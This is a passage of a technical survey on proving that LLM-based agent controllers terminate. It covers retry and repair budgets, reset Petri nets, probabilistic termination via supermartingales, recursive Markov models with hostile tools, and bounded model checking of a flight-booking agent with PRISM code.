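| All four succeed at once | 4 | (0, 10) |

This run makes 15 attempts. In general, R repairs divide a run into at most R + 1 passes, and node v makes at most m_v attempts in each pass. The total is therefore at most

(R + 1) Σ m_v,

which is 3 × 15 = 45 for this plan. Without repair (R = 0) the maximum would be 15, the same as in Graph Harness with two retries per node.

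A run can make all 45 attempts if the last node can reopen the first. If only Book_Flight can trigger a repair and only Search_Flights and later nodes reopen, the maximum is 33. Send_Itinerary cannot start until Book_Flight succeeds, so the three passes allow at most 12, 9 and 12 attempts. Bhardwaj and colleagues keep the looser formula because a developer can calculate its limit from the settings without tracing which nodes a repair reopens.

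The theorem assumes that every attempt and every check ends, and that no node is waiting for a person's approval. An attempt may be a whole agent run, so 45 attempts with a limit of 30 steps each can take up to 1,350 steps. The repair count also has to survive a crash, so the controller reads it from a log on disk. When Bhardwaj and colleagues removed this safeguard as a test, the run never ended.

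Repair can repeat side effects too. If Send_Itinerary could reopen Search_Flights, Book_Flight would run again after it had bought a ticket. A fixed booking identifier would prevent a second purchase of the same flight, but the new search might lead to a different flight, which would need a new identifier.

### One repair budget or one per node

Bhardwaj and colleagues insist on a single repair budget for the whole run. They argue that if each node had its own budget, two nodes could repair each other forever. In their diagram, nodes P and Q take turns, "each decrements only its own counter", and both always have repairs left.

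This is wrong as stated. If P and Q start with two repairs each and nothing restores either counter, every repair lowers the sum of the counters by one, so neither node has any repairs left after four. The diagram also contradicts the paper's definition of repair, which lets a node reopen only nodes it depends on. In an acyclic graph, P and Q cannot depend on each other.

A run can continue forever if a repair by one node restores another node's repair budget. Suppose that Choose_Flight and Book_Flight can both reopen Search_Flights, and each has a budget of two repairs. Choose_Flight fails when every fare is above $500, and Book_Flight fails when the chosen fare is no longer available. The fares change between searches so that these two failures alternate.

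| Node that triggers the repair | Repairs left (Choose_Flight, Book_Flight) if nothing restores them | Repairs left if each repair refills the other node's budget |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Choose_Flight | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Book_Flight | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Choose_Flight | 0, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Book_Flight | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Choose_Flight | No repair possible, so the run ends | 1, 2 |

If repair budgets are refilled, the same pattern repeats forever. A developer could easily make this mistake, because every repair reopens both nodes and restores their attempts, and the same code might also restore their repair budgets.

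The warning is therefore justified for repair budgets that other repairs can refill. If nothing refills them, per-node budgets work as well as a global budget equal to their sum. If r_v is the repair budget of node v, the run makes at most (1 + Σ r_v) Σ m_v attempts. For the two budgets in the table, the limit is 5 × 15 = 75 attempts.

A global budget is still the safer choice, since there is only one counter to protect from resets, and letting another node trigger repairs does not raise the total number allowed. Bhardwaj and colleagues' controller rejects a graph if it allows repair without a global budget or if its nodes specify different values for that budget.

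### Counters that can be reset

Petri nets are a standard model of processes that use counters. A Petri net has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which remove tokens from some places and add tokens to others. A marking gives the number of tokens in every place. For example, one place could hold a token for each remaining attempt at Book_Flight. Each attempt removes a token, and no attempt can start once the place is empty.

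A reset arc lets a transition empty a place, however many tokens it holds. *Soundness of Workflow Nets with Reset Arcs is Undecidable!*, by van der Aalst, van Hee and colleagues, specifies that the transition empties the place before adding new tokens. A repair can therefore restore a budget to exactly three by emptying the place and adding three tokens.

Reset arcs make some questions about Petri nets undecidable, but termination is not one of them.

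| Question | Ordinary Petri nets | With reset arcs |
|---|---|---|
| Termination: does every run end? | Decidable | Decidable |
| Coverability: can the net reach at least a given number of tokens in every place? | Decidable | Decidable |
| Reachability: can it reach exactly a given marking? | Decidable | Undecidable |
| Workflow soundness: can the process always still finish properly? | Decidable | Undecidable |

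Bhardwaj and colleagues report these results correctly in their review of earlier work. Elsewhere, they say that no general procedure is available for graphs with repair because soundness is undecidable, but this does not rule out a general procedure for checking termination.

Soundness and termination are different properties. A workflow is sound if, from every marking it can reach, it can still reach the final one, with one token in the final place and none elsewhere. (The classical definition also requires that every transition can occur in some run.) An agent can be sound without terminating if it may search for a flight forever but could always still find one. An agent that gives up after three attempts terminates, but it is not sound if it stops without reaching the final marking.

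The procedure for deciding termination depends on the fact that extra tokens never block a transition, even with reset arcs. If a run leads from one marking to another with at least as many tokens in every place, the net can repeat the same transitions forever. Conversely, every infinite run contains two such markings. A program can follow all possible runs and cut each one off when such a pair appears. The resulting tree is finite by König's lemma, and the net has an infinite run exactly if the program had to cut one off. In the example with refills, the program would cut off the run when the budgets return to "1, 2". *On Petri Nets with Hierarchical Special Arcs* (2017) extends this method to nets in which some transitions also require certain places to be empty.

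This procedure can be impractically slow. *ω-Petri nets* (2013) cites a proof that termination with reset arcs is Ackermann-hard, so the worst-case time grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. It also proves that termination is undecidable for nets that have reset arcs and even one transition that can add any number of tokens to a place. Letting the user refill a retry budget to any number would add such a transition.

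Van der Aalst and colleagues prove that soundness is undecidable by showing that a test for it would also decide reachability. They take any net with reset arcs and any target marking, and build a workflow around them. The workflow can remove the target's tokens from the net at any time. If other tokens remain, a clean-up transition can use one of them to empty everything and finish properly. If the net had reached the target exactly, no tokens remain for the clean-up and the workflow is stuck. So the workflow is sound if and only if the net cannot reach the target.

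Blondin, Finkel and colleagues (2024) proved in *Soundness of reset workflow nets* that the last open variant, whether a workflow is sound for every number of cases that start together, is also undecidable. They also found a procedure that always correctly reports either that the workflow is sound for a single case or that it is unsound for some number of cases.

This kind of undecidability requires token counts that can grow without limit, but retry budgets have fixed maximums. *Acyclic Petri and Workflow Nets with Resets* (Chistikov, Czerwiński et al., 2023) proves that reachability is decidable for acyclic workflow nets with resets, because the number of tokens in each place is bounded. In the five-node plan, each node has 0 to 3 attempts left and the run has 0 to 2 repairs left, which gives at most 4⁵ × 3 = 3,072 combinations. A program could check every case, even after adding the status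 of each node (waiting, succeeded or failed). The formula (R + 1) Σ m_v is still useful because a developer can calculate it by hand before the run.

### Stopping when nothing changes

An agent that is stuck on one node normally uses up all its attempts. To stop it earlier, Bhardwaj and colleagues add a no-progress window. The controller ends the loop after w attempts in a row with no change in a measure of progress, which it takes from the gate's evidence and not from the agent's own account. One such measure is the number of tests that fail. If the last change came at attempt j, the loop makes at most

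min(m, w + j)

attempts, with j = 0 if nothing ever changed. With m = 10 and w = 3, a loop that is stuck from the start ends after three attempts, and one that last changed something at attempt 9 ends after ten.

The window cannot replace the limit m, because a change need not be an improvement. If an agent keeps switching between a version that fails two tests and one that fails three, the measure changes every time and the window never stops the agent. The window would be enough if only a new lowest number of failures counted as progress, since that number could serve as a ranking function, like the violation count in Post-SQLFix. A narrow window may also stop an agent just before an attempt that would have succeeded.

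Bhardwaj and colleagues tested retry limits on a loop that adds missing checksums to data records. The worker was an ordinary deterministic program that repaired one record per attempt, and the limit was ten attempts. The number of attempts matched the prediction in all nine workloads, which had from 1 to 16 faulty records. With up to ten faulty records, the loop took one attempt per record and finished, and with 12 or 16 it stopped after ten attempts.

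They then set the window to three and made the worker stall after zero, one, two or four attempts that repaired a record. Each time, the loop ended after exactly three more attempts, as the formula predicts. With four repairing attempts it ended after seven in total, and with none it ended after three, seven fewer than the ten allowed.

At the measured median of 48.3 seconds per model turn, seven attempts take almost six minutes. The match in all four cases confirms that the controller counts correctly, but because the worker was deterministic, it doesn't show how often a language model would stall. Neither experiment included repair, so neither tested the bound (R + 1) Σ m_v.

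The test with a stalled worker was still worth running because it can reveal faults that tests in which the worker always makes progress cannot. In an earlier version of the controller, for example, the window never took effect for workers that ran as separate programs, because the controller compared the files with a snapshot it never updated.

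## Stopping with probability one

If the controller sets no limit and no quantity falls at every step, an infinite run is usually possible, but it may have probability zero. That depends on how likely the model is to end the run at each point, so a proof of almost-sure termination needs an assumption about those probabilities.

### The geometric bound

Suppose that each attempt ends the run with probability at least ε, whatever happened before it. The run survives the first attempt with probability at most 1 − ε. If it does, it survives the second with probability at most 1 − ε again, and so on. The chance of surviving n attempts is therefore at most

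(1 − ε)ⁿ,

which shrinks towards zero, so the run ends with probability one. The average number of attempts is at most 1/ε. With ε = 0.2, no more than 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, of runs are still going after 20 attempts, and the average run makes at most five.

The proof needs a single ε that works for every attempt. Suppose that the first attempt succeeds with probability 1/4, the second with 1/9, the third with 1/16 and so on, because the context fills up with failed attempts that the model tends to repeat. Every attempt can succeed, but the chance that the first n attempts all fail is (n + 2)/(2n + 2), which falls toward 1/2 as n grows, so half of all runs never end.

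An agent with bounded memory avoids this problem if its probabilities depend only on its current state. Suppose it has 10 states, can reach the end from each of them, and makes every possible move with probability at least 0.1. The shortest route to the end from any state takes at most 10 moves, so the agent ends within the next 10 steps with probability at least 0.1¹⁰. The geometric bound then applies to blocks of 10 steps. The agent therefore stops with probability one, but the bound is weak because 0.1¹⁰ is only one in ten billion.

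### Correlated attempts

The condition "whatever happened before it" is the weak point of the geometric bound, because a failed attempt is evidence that the task is hard and the next attempt faces the same task.

Suppose 10% of tasks can never succeed and each attempt at the others succeeds half the time. The first attempt then succeeds 45% of the time. If every attempt independently had a 45% chance, the share of runs still going after 20 attempts would be 0.55²⁰, about 6 in a million. The true share is about 10%, because every run on an impossible task is still going.

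| Attempt | Runs that get this far | Share of them that are impossible | Chance that the attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10% | 45% |
| 2 | 55% | 18% | 41% |
| 3 | 32.5% | 31% | 35% |
| 5 | 15.6% | 64% | 18% |
| 10 | 10.2% | 98% | 0.9% |

Runs can also be long when every task can succeed. Suppose the chance of success per attempt is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks. The share of runs unfinished after n attempts is then 1/(n + 1), which is 4.8% after 20. If attempts were independent and each succeeded at the average rate of one half, only about one run in a million would be unfinished after 20. With the varying rates, runs still end with probability one, but the average number of attempts is infinite, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum.

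Published success rates with and without retries indirectly measure the correlation between attempts. RainFall's first query succeeded on 84% of its 358 programs. After up to five more queries, 25 programs remained unproved, even though RainFall gave the model the reason each attempt had failed. Five independent queries with the same 84% success rate would almost certainly have proved all the remaining programs.

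Feedback can also make later attempts better than the first. In Thompson's experiment, retries raised the larger model's success rate from 48% to 98%. Independent attempts that each had a 48% chance of success would give 93% after four attempts and 96% after five. The smaller model never succeeded, so the only safe value of ε for it was 0.

Developers can estimate such probabilities from records of past runs, but how they group the records matters. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) estimates them to predict when an agent is heading for an unsafe state. It describes each moment of a run by a list of true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on, and counts how often one combination follows another. In its kitchen example, 31 of 184 moves from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" led to "stove on", a probability of 16.85%. Together, these probabilities form a Markov chain,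 a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.

A chain with a single state for "still trying" would fit the tasks in the table poorly. If the records stop at 20 attempts, the average task has 3.8 attempts and 0.9 successes, so the estimated chance of success per attempt is 0.9/3.8, or about 24%. The chain then predicts that 0.45% of runs fail all 20 attempts, but the true figure is 10%. Adding the number of earlier failures to the state would fix this, since the estimated chance of success could then decline as failures accumulate.

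Wang and colleagues also add a small constant to the count of every move that is valid in the domain, so that moves missing from the records still get a nonzero probability. This is prudent for predicting accidents but risky for proving termination. Suppose the records show an agent repeating one state 200 times and never leaving it. If the constant is 1 and the valid moves are to stay or to leave, the estimated chance of leaving is 1/202 at each step. The chain would then eventually leave that state with probability one, even if the real agent never does.

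A designer can make the assumption true by having the controller end the run at random, say with probability 1/100 after each step. The geometric bound then holds for any model and any tools. But at that probability, the controller would end 26% of long runs within the first 30 steps, while about one in 23,000 would still pass 1,000 steps. A fixed step limit is better because it never ends a run before the limit and no run can exceed it.

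### Quantities that fall on average

The geometric bound does not account for partial progress. An agent fixing tests may be making steady progress even when it has almost no chance of finishing on its next attempt. *Probabilistic Program Analysis with Martingales* (Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan, 2013) covers such cases by replacing the ranking function with a quantity that may rise at some steps but falls on average.

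A supermartingale is a sequence of random values in which the next value is, on average, no higher than the current one, given everything so far. It is a ranking supermartingale if the average drop is at least some fixed ε > 0 at every step and the values never go below some fixed floor. Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan prove that a ranking supermartingale that starts above zero reaches zero or less with probability one. An agent that stops at that point therefore terminates with probability one.

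The proof also bounds the length of the run. Let V be the starting value, and suppose first that the quantity cannot go below zero. Every step lowers its expected value by at least ε, so after any number of steps, the total expected drop is at least ε times the expected number of steps taken. The total drop cannot exceed V. So the expected number of steps is at most

V/ε,

a bound that *Supermartingales, Ranking Functions and Probabilistic Lambda Calculus* (2021) states in general form. If infinite runs had positive probability, the expected number would be infinite, so the run must end with probability one.

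Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan's example is a race between a tortoise at position 30 and a hare at 0. In each round the tortoise moves forward by 1, and with probability 1/2 the hare jumps a random distance between 0 and 10. The loop ends when the hare is ahead. An infinite run is possible, because the hare might never jump. But the hare moves forward 2.5 per round on average, so the gap shrinks by an average of 1.5. The last jump can carry the hare up to 9 past the tortoise, so the gap falls by at most 39 in total, and the race lasts at most 39/1.5 = 26 rounds on average.

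Suppose a coding agent starts with 6 failing tests. Each attempt fixes one test with probability 0.6, breaks one with probability 0.3 and otherwise changes nothing. The number of failing tests can rise, so it is not a ranking function, but it falls by 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 per attempt on average. The expected number of attempts is therefore at most 6/0.3 = 20.

These probabilities have to hold in every state, and the last failing test may well be the hardest. Suppose that, with one test left, the chance of fixing it is only 0.1 and the chance of breaking another is still 0.3. The number of failing tests then rises on average in that state, so it is no longer a supermartingale. Counting the last test as 20 and every other failing test as 10/3 gives a quantity that falls by exactly 1 on average in every state. With one test left, for example, its average next value is 0.1 × 0 + 0.6 × 20 + 0.3 × 23⅓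 = 19. It starts at 20 + 5 × 10/3, so the average number of attempts is about 37.

That quantity is the expected number of attempts remaining. If all choices are random and this number is finite in every state, it falls by one per step on average, so a ranking supermartingale exists. But finding it can be as hard as solving the original problem.

Whether an agent fixes more tests than it breaks on average matters far more than whether it is guaranteed to stop. If the original probabilities are swapped, each attempt fixes a test with probability 0.3 and breaks one with probability 0.6. In a project with 40 tests, the agent has finitely many states, so it still succeeds with probability one, but starting from 6 failing tests it needs about 7 trillion attempts on average.

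Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan consider only programs in which every choice is random, but an agent's tools may respond in ways nobody can assign a probability to. *Stochastic Invariants for Probabilistic Termination* (2016) proves the bound for programs that combine random choices with choices made by a scheduler, a strategy that may be hostile. The average drop must be at least ε whatever the scheduler does. If a hostile tool can vary the chance of breaking a test between 0.1 and 0.3, the coding agent still needs at most 20 attempts on average. If the tool can also lower the chance of fixing a test to 0.3, the average drop can be zero, so the number of failing tests is no longer a ranking supermartingale.

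### When the average does not fall

Suppose that each attempt fixes a test with probability 0.45 and breaks one with probability 0.45, and that new tests can always break. The number of failing tests is then equally likely to rise or fall. The agent still reaches zero failing tests with probability one, but the expected number of attempts is infinite. No ranking supermartingale can prove termination here, because the method applies only when the expected time is finite, as *New Approaches for Almost-Sure Termination of Probabilistic Programs* (2018) notes.

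Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana (2024), in *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination*, use two quantities instead of one. The first must not rise on average, and the second measures the distance to the end and must always have some chance of falling. In this example, the number of failing tests can serve as both:

1. Pick a high level, such as 600 failing tests. Since the number does not rise on average from its starting value of 6, the chance that it ever reaches 600 is at most 6/600, or 1%.
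2. As long as the number stays below 600, the agent could fix every failing test in a row. This is extremely unlikely, but its probability is at least 0.45⁶⁰⁰ each time. By the geometric bound, the number cannot stay between 0 and 600 forever, except with probability zero.
3. So the agent finishes with probability at least 99%. A level of 6,000 gives 99.9%, and so on without limit, so the probability must be 1.

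Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana's rule allows choices made by an adversary as well as random ones. They also prove the converse, that every program in their model that ends almost surely has a suitable pair of quantities. This settles a question that had been open for 40 years. Their model excludes random draws from continuous ranges and choices among infinitely many options. No algorithm can find the pair for every such program, since termination is undecidable.

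*Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) uses a rule of this kind as part of proofs about other long-run behaviour. These proofs could suit an agent that should never stop, such as the voice-commanded robot.

### Tasks that create tasks

An agent with a stack may have to finish many tasks before the run ends. In *Recursive Markov Chains, Stochastic Grammars, and Monotone Systems of Nonlinear Equations*, Etessami and Yannakakis study finite Markov chains that can call one another like procedures. These chains are equivalent to pushdown systems with a probability on every move.

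Take a research agent in which each task splits into two tasks of the same kind with probability p and otherwise returns. Let q be the probability that a task, with everything it creates, eventually finishes. Either it returns at once, with probability 1 − p, or it splits and both parts have to finish, with probability p × q². So

q = (1 − p) + pq².

Moving everything to one side and factorising gives (q − 1)(pq − (1 − p)) = 0, which has the solutions q = 1 and q = (1 − p)/p. Etessami and Yannakakis prove that the termination probability is always the smallest non-negative solution, so

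q = min(1, (1 − p)/p).

To see why the smallest solution is right, let x_k be the probability that the task finishes with calls nested at most k levels deep. Then x₀ = 0, and each further level gives x_{k+1} = (1 − p) + p(x_k)². For p = 0.6, the first values are 0, 0.4, 0.496, 0.548 and 0.580. They keep rising but stay below 2/3, because whenever x_k is below 2/3, so is x_{k+1}. Every run that ends has finite depth, so x_k converges to q.

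The average number of tasks, m, follows from a similar equation. The first task always runs, and with probability p it adds two more, each of which accounts for m tasks on average, so m = 1 + 2pm. For p below 1/2, this gives m = 1/(1 − 2p). At p = 1/2 the equation becomes m = 1 + m, which no finite number satisfies.

| Chance of splitting, p | Chance that the run ends | Average number of tasks | Chance of more than 1,000 tasks |
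|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 5 | About one in a trillion |
| 0.5 | 1 | Infinite | 2.5% |
| 0.6 | 2/3 | Infinite | 33.3% |

At p = 0.5, the number of open tasks is equally likely to rise or fall by one, like the number of failing tests when fixing and breaking are equally likely. The run ends almost surely, but its expected length is infinite. Brázdil, Kiefer and colleagues (2010), in *Runtime Analysis of Probabilistic Programs with Unbounded Recursion*, prove that all probabilistic pushdown systems show the same contrast between finite and infinite expected running time. The chance of a long run falls exponentially with its length when the expected time is finite, but only polynomially when it is infinite.

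In a finite Markov chain, whether the run ends with probability one depends only on which moves are possible. With a stack, it can also depend on how probable those moves are. The splitting task has the same possible moves in all three rows, but does not end with probability one in all of them. A small error in p can therefore lead to the wrong conclusion. At p = 0.49 every run ends, after 50 tasks on average, while at p = 0.51 about 4% of runs never end. An estimate of p from 1,000 observed tasks has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which is too large to tell these two cases apart.

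For a general agent, Etessami and Yannakakis set up one equation for each starting point of a task and each way the task can return. Some solutions cannot be expressed exactly by any formula built from arithmetic and roots. For example, a task that returns with probability 1/2, creates five copies of itself with probability 1/6 and otherwise gets stuck ends with probability 0.5055…. An algorithm can still decide whether the probability is 1, or compare it with any given fraction, using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the model.

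In practice one would approximate the solution. Computing x₁, x₂, x₃, … always works but can be very slow. At p = 0.5, it takes about 2,000 rounds to get within 0.001 of the correct answer. Newton's method, which replaces the curve with a tangent line at each round, halves the error each round in this example and needs only 10 rounds. Etessami and Yannakakis prove that a version of it always converges to the right solution.

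### Hostile tools and a stack

All these calculations assume a known probability for every tool result. If a hostile website supplies the results, we want to know how low it can push the probability that the agent stops. The model is then a pushdown Markov decision process, in which some moves are random and an adversary chooses the others.

Etessami and Yannakakis, in *Recursive Markov Decision Processes and Recursive Stochastic Games*, prove that no procedure can decide, for every recursive Markov decision process, whether the run ends with probability one whatever strategy the adversary uses. The proof starts from probabilistic automata, which read a word and move at random between finitely many states, with probabilities that depend on each letter. No procedure can decide, for every such automaton, whether it accepts some word with probability above 1/2.

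A stack-based agent can imitate this automaton. The adversary chooses which subtask to call, then which subtask that one calls, and so on, with each call standing for a letter. When the subtasks return, each changes the agent's status at random, as the automaton would change its state on that letter. The adversary has to choose the whole word before any of these changes happen, so it can't adapt to them. (To stop it from calling subtasks for ever, each call also has a 50% chance of ending the process early, with odds that give the adversary no advantage.)

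The final status then determines whether a splitting task returns or splits in two. The adversary can prevent almost-sure termination if and only if it can raise the chance of splitting above 1/2, which it can do if and only if the automaton accepts some word with probability above 1/2. A procedure for deciding almost-sure termination would therefore decide whether such a word exists, which is undecidable.

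This result concerns the lowest probability that an adversary can force, and it leaves open whether one can approximate that probability. For the highest probability, Etessami and Yannakakis prove a stronger result: no procedure can distinguish processes in which the best strategy reaches a given outcome with probability 1 from those in which no strategy does so with probability above, say, 1%.

Several restrictions make the lowest termination probability easier to analyse:

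| Restriction on the agent | What one can compute against hostile tools |
|---|---|
| Finitely many configurations | The exact probability, in polynomial time |
| Each subtask can return in only one way | Whether the probability is 1, and an approximation of it, both in polynomial time |
| As above, and no task makes another call after one has returned | The exact probability, in polynomial time |
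| All frames are identical, so only the height of the stack matters | Whether the probability is 1, and some approximations |
| None | No general procedure decides whether the probability is 1 |

Termination is easier to analyze when subtasks return in only one way, because the adversary then has a best strategy that always makes the same choice at the same point in a task, regardless of the stack or the history. If a hostile site can set the chance of splitting to 0.4 or 0.6 each time, it does best by always choosing 0.6, and the run ends with probability 2/3.

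The booking agent does not meet this condition, because Book_Flight can return with or without a ticket and Plan_Trip acts differently in each case. Any agent whose subtasks report success or failure to their callers has the same problem.

Koohestani and colleagues are therefore too optimistic about stack-based agents. They model such an agent with unpredictable tools as a pushdown decision process, which they call "amenable to quantitative model checking", and place the undecidability of reachability questions in the class of agents with unlimited read-write memory. This placement is right if every tool result has a known probability or if the agent has bounded memory. If the tools are hostile, undecidability already appears for stack-based agents. The stronger result also rules out even a rough general approximation of the highest probability of reaching an unsafe configuration, which is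 the safety question they propose.

Capping the stack depth restores computability, but it does not make the agent stop. With three control states, three kinds of frame and at most five frames on the stack, there are 3 × (1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243) = 1,092 configurations, few enough for a program to compute the exact worst case. With a cap of 20 frames there are almost 16 billion, so either the cap must be low or the program must avoid listing every configuration.

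## Checking runs up to a fixed length

A bounded-execution query is a question about what an agent can do within a given number of steps, k, or how likely it is to do it. Because the query covers only k steps, a program can often check every possibility, even for kinds of agents whose unlimited behaviour no procedure can decide. The program works on a finite abstraction, a model of the agent with finitely many states, each of which stands for many real ones. Whether its answer holds for the real agent depends on how faithful the model is.

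### From an agent to a finite model

A real agent's configuration consists of its conversation history, stored files and controller variables at a given moment. A finite abstraction assigns each configuration to one of finitely many abstract states. Koohestani and colleagues draw an arrow from one abstract state to another if some configuration in the first can lead to a configuration in the second in one step.

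We can model the booking agent by recording only its current stage as Search, Book or Done. A step is one search or one booking attempt. Search leads to Book if the agent finds a suitable fare and back to Search if it doesn't. Book leads to Done if the purchase goes through and back to Search if the fare has gone. These three states and four transitions represent every conversation the agent could have.

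A developer who wants to check more than the agent's stage needs a model with more states. One of Koohestani and colleagues' booking controllers has five stages and stores a destination, a date and a budget. If there are 50 destinations, 30 dates and 10 budget bands, and each field can also be empty, the model has at most 5 × 51 × 31 × 11 = 86,955 states. A program can still analyze a model of this size to compute, for example, how likely the agent is to book without the user's confirmation.

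### What a check of k steps can prove

The three-state model has an infinite run, because Search can repeat forever. Suppose the controller allows two retries in the whole run. Every failed search or booking uses one, and a failure with none left ends the run. Adding the number of retries left to the state gives a model with eight states.

| State | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
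| Search, 2 left | Book, 2 left | Search, 1 left |
| Book, 2 left | Done | Search, 1 left |
| Search, 1 left | Book, 1 left | Search, 0 left |
| Book, 1 left | Done | Search, 0 left |
| Search, 0 left | Book, 0 left | Gave up |
| Book, 0 left | Done | Gave up |

This model has no cycle, because a failure lowers the number of retries left and a success moves the agent closer to Done. In the longest runs, the agent finds a fare three times and tries to book it three times, which takes six steps.

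A program can establish this limit by checking whether any run reaches k + 1 steps. For k = 5 it finds a six-step run, but for k = 6 it finds no run that reaches seven steps, which proves that every run ends within six. Longer runs need no separate check, because any such run, including an infinite one, would have to begin with seven steps.

The three-state model has a run of k steps for every k, but the program doesn't have to keep raising k to find that out. In a model with n states, a run of n steps visits n + 1 states, counting repeats, so at least one state occurs twice. The agent can then repeat the steps between the two occurrences forever. The program can therefore decide whether every run of the model ends by checking whether any run lasts n steps.

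A check that nothing bad happens within k steps is much weaker. Suppose compaction removes the record of a purchase from the conversation, and the agent then buys a second ticket at step 40. A check of the first 30 steps would miss the second purchase. A 30-step check would be conclusive only if no run could last longer than 30 steps. In the eight-state model, no run exceeds six steps, so a six-step check covers every possible run.

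*Agenra* (2026) describes a system for authorising agents' tool calls that includes a search of this kind. The search explores runs built from finite sets of calls and results, up to a chosen length. A proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, shows that the search covers the finite model it receives, but not that this model includes every call and result that can occur. The search can also report violations that would never occur in the real system, so the authorisation system replays each reported violation on the tools.

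### When the answer applies to the real agent

If every run of the model ends, every run of the real agent ends too. Suppose the agent had an infinite run. Replacing each configuration with its abstract state would then give an infinite run of the model, because each step follows an arrow. This argument requires the model to have an arrow for every real move, including easily forgotten ones such as a timeout, a malformed reply or a new message from the user.

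The converse does not hold, as we saw for stacks with the frame label "Search". The three-state model ignores the limit of two retries, so it has a spurious run, meaning an infinite run that the agent can't follow. Koohestani and colleagues call an abstraction exact if any two configurations in the same abstract state allow the same abstract moves. The three-state model is not exact in this sense.

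*'Put the Car on the Stand'* (2023) summarises the standard remedy, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement:

1. A program checks the property on the abstraction. If it holds there, it holds for the real system.
2. Otherwise the program gets a counterexample and tests whether the real system can follow it. If so, the property is false.
3. If the counterexample is spurious, the program splits the abstract states that caused it and goes back to 1.

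For the booking agent, the counterexample is an endless series of failed searches. The real controller stops after the third failure, so the counterexample is spurious. Splitting Search and Book by the number of retries left gives the eight-state model, which has no infinite run. Termination is undecidable for agents with unlimited memory, so for some of them this procedure must go on splitting forever.

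Some checks cover only the structure of the model. *Agentproof* (2026) presents a tool that extracts workflow graphs from four agent frameworks, including LangGraph and CrewAI, and checks them for faults such as dead ends and unreachable exits. The tool takes less than a second on graphs of up to 5,000 nodes, and such faults were common among the 18 workflows in its evaluation. The three-state booking model would pass both checks because the agent can reach Done from every state, but the agent could still search forever.

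### The booking agent with probabilities

If every outcome has a known probability, the model becomes a Markov chain. Suppose there is no retry limit. A search succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise repeats, and a booking succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise returns to Search.

Let s, b and d be the probabilities that the agent is in Search, Book and Done after some number of steps. One step later they are

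- Search: 0.3s + 0.2b
- Book: 0.7s
- Done: d + 0.8b

| Steps | Search | Book | Done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0.161 | 0.728 |
| 4 | 0.0655 | 0.0777 | 0.8568 |

The agent has a 56% probability of terminating within two steps, 72.8% within three, 85.7% within four and 99.6% within ten. About three runs in 100 million take more than 30 steps.

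The expected number of steps follows from two equations. Let S be the expected number from Search and B the expected number from Book. Each step counts as one, so

S = 1 + 0.3S + 0.7B and B = 1 + 0.2S.

Substituting the second into the first gives 0.56S = 1.7, so S is about 3.04.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) applies a general version of this calculation to agents. Let Q be the matrix of probabilities for moves between unfinished states, and R the column of probabilities of finishing successfully from each. The chance of success within k steps is the entry for the starting state in

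(I − Qᵏ)NR, where N = (I − Q)⁻¹.

The entries of N are the expected numbers of visits to each state. The booking agent is expected to make 1.79 searches and 1.25 booking attempts, which add up to the same 3.04 steps. These figures show a developer which tool accounts for most of the steps.

With the limit of two retries, every run ends within six steps. A search followed by a booking succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the agent gets three chances, so it buys a ticket with probability 1 − 0.44³, or 91.5%, and gives up in the other 8.5% of runs.

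### The same query in a model checker

Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm do these calculations automatically. In PRISM's language, which Storm also accepts, the booking agent looks like this:

```
dtmc
module booking
  s : [0..2] init 0;   // 0 = Search, 1 = Book, 2 = Done
  [] s=0 -> 0.7:(s'=1) + 0.3:(s'=0);
  [] s=1 -> 0.8:(s'=2) + 0.2:(s'=0);
  [] s=2 -> 1:(s'=2);
endmodule
rewards "steps"
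  s<2 : 1;
endrewards
```

The first line declares a Markov chain, and s' is the value of s after the step. The query `P=? [ F<=4 s=2 ]` returns the probability of reaching Done within four steps, which is 0.8568. The query `R{"steps"}=? [ F s=2 ]` returns the expected number of steps, about 3.04.

Nobody may know the probabilities of some tool results. The model then becomes a Markov decision process, in which some choices have no probability and the model checker computes the best and worst cases over all of them. Suppose the travel site can be busy at any step, which lowers the chance of a successful search to 0.5 and that of a successful booking to 0.6. The first line changes to `mdp`, and the rules for s=0 and s=1 become:

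```
[normal] s=0 -> 0.7:(s'=1) + 0.3:(s'=0);
[busy]   s=0 -> 0.5:(s'=1) + 0.5:(s'=0);
[normal] s=1 -> 0.8:(s'=2) + 0.2:(s'=0);
[busy]   s=1 -> 0.6:(s'=2) + 0.4:(s'=0);
```

The query `Pmin=? [ F<=4 s=2 ]` returns the lowest probability of finishing within four steps, over all patterns of busy and normal steps. One can compute it backwards from the last step. With one step left, the agent finishes from Book with probability at least 0.6 and cannot finish from Search. With two steps left, it finishes from Search with probability at least 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and so on. The query `R{"steps"}max=? [ F s=2 ]` gives the longest expected run.

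| Query | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Ends within 2 steps | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Ends within 3 steps | 0.728 | 0.45 |
| Ends within 4 steps | 0.857 | 0.585 |
| Expected number of steps | 3.04 | 5 |

A hostile site could refuse every search. If we add a third rule for s=0 that always leads back to Search, the worst-case probability of finishing is 0 for every k, and the worst-case expected number of steps is infinite.

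Small errors in a model's probabilities can affect the result more than the choice of strategy does. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) analyses a children's board game with about 22,500 states, in which the players must pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. With a fair die and the best strategy, they win 63% of the time. If the probability of each face can differ from 1/6 by up to 1/36, their chance of winning can be anywhere from 43% to 80%, a much larger effect than their strategy has.

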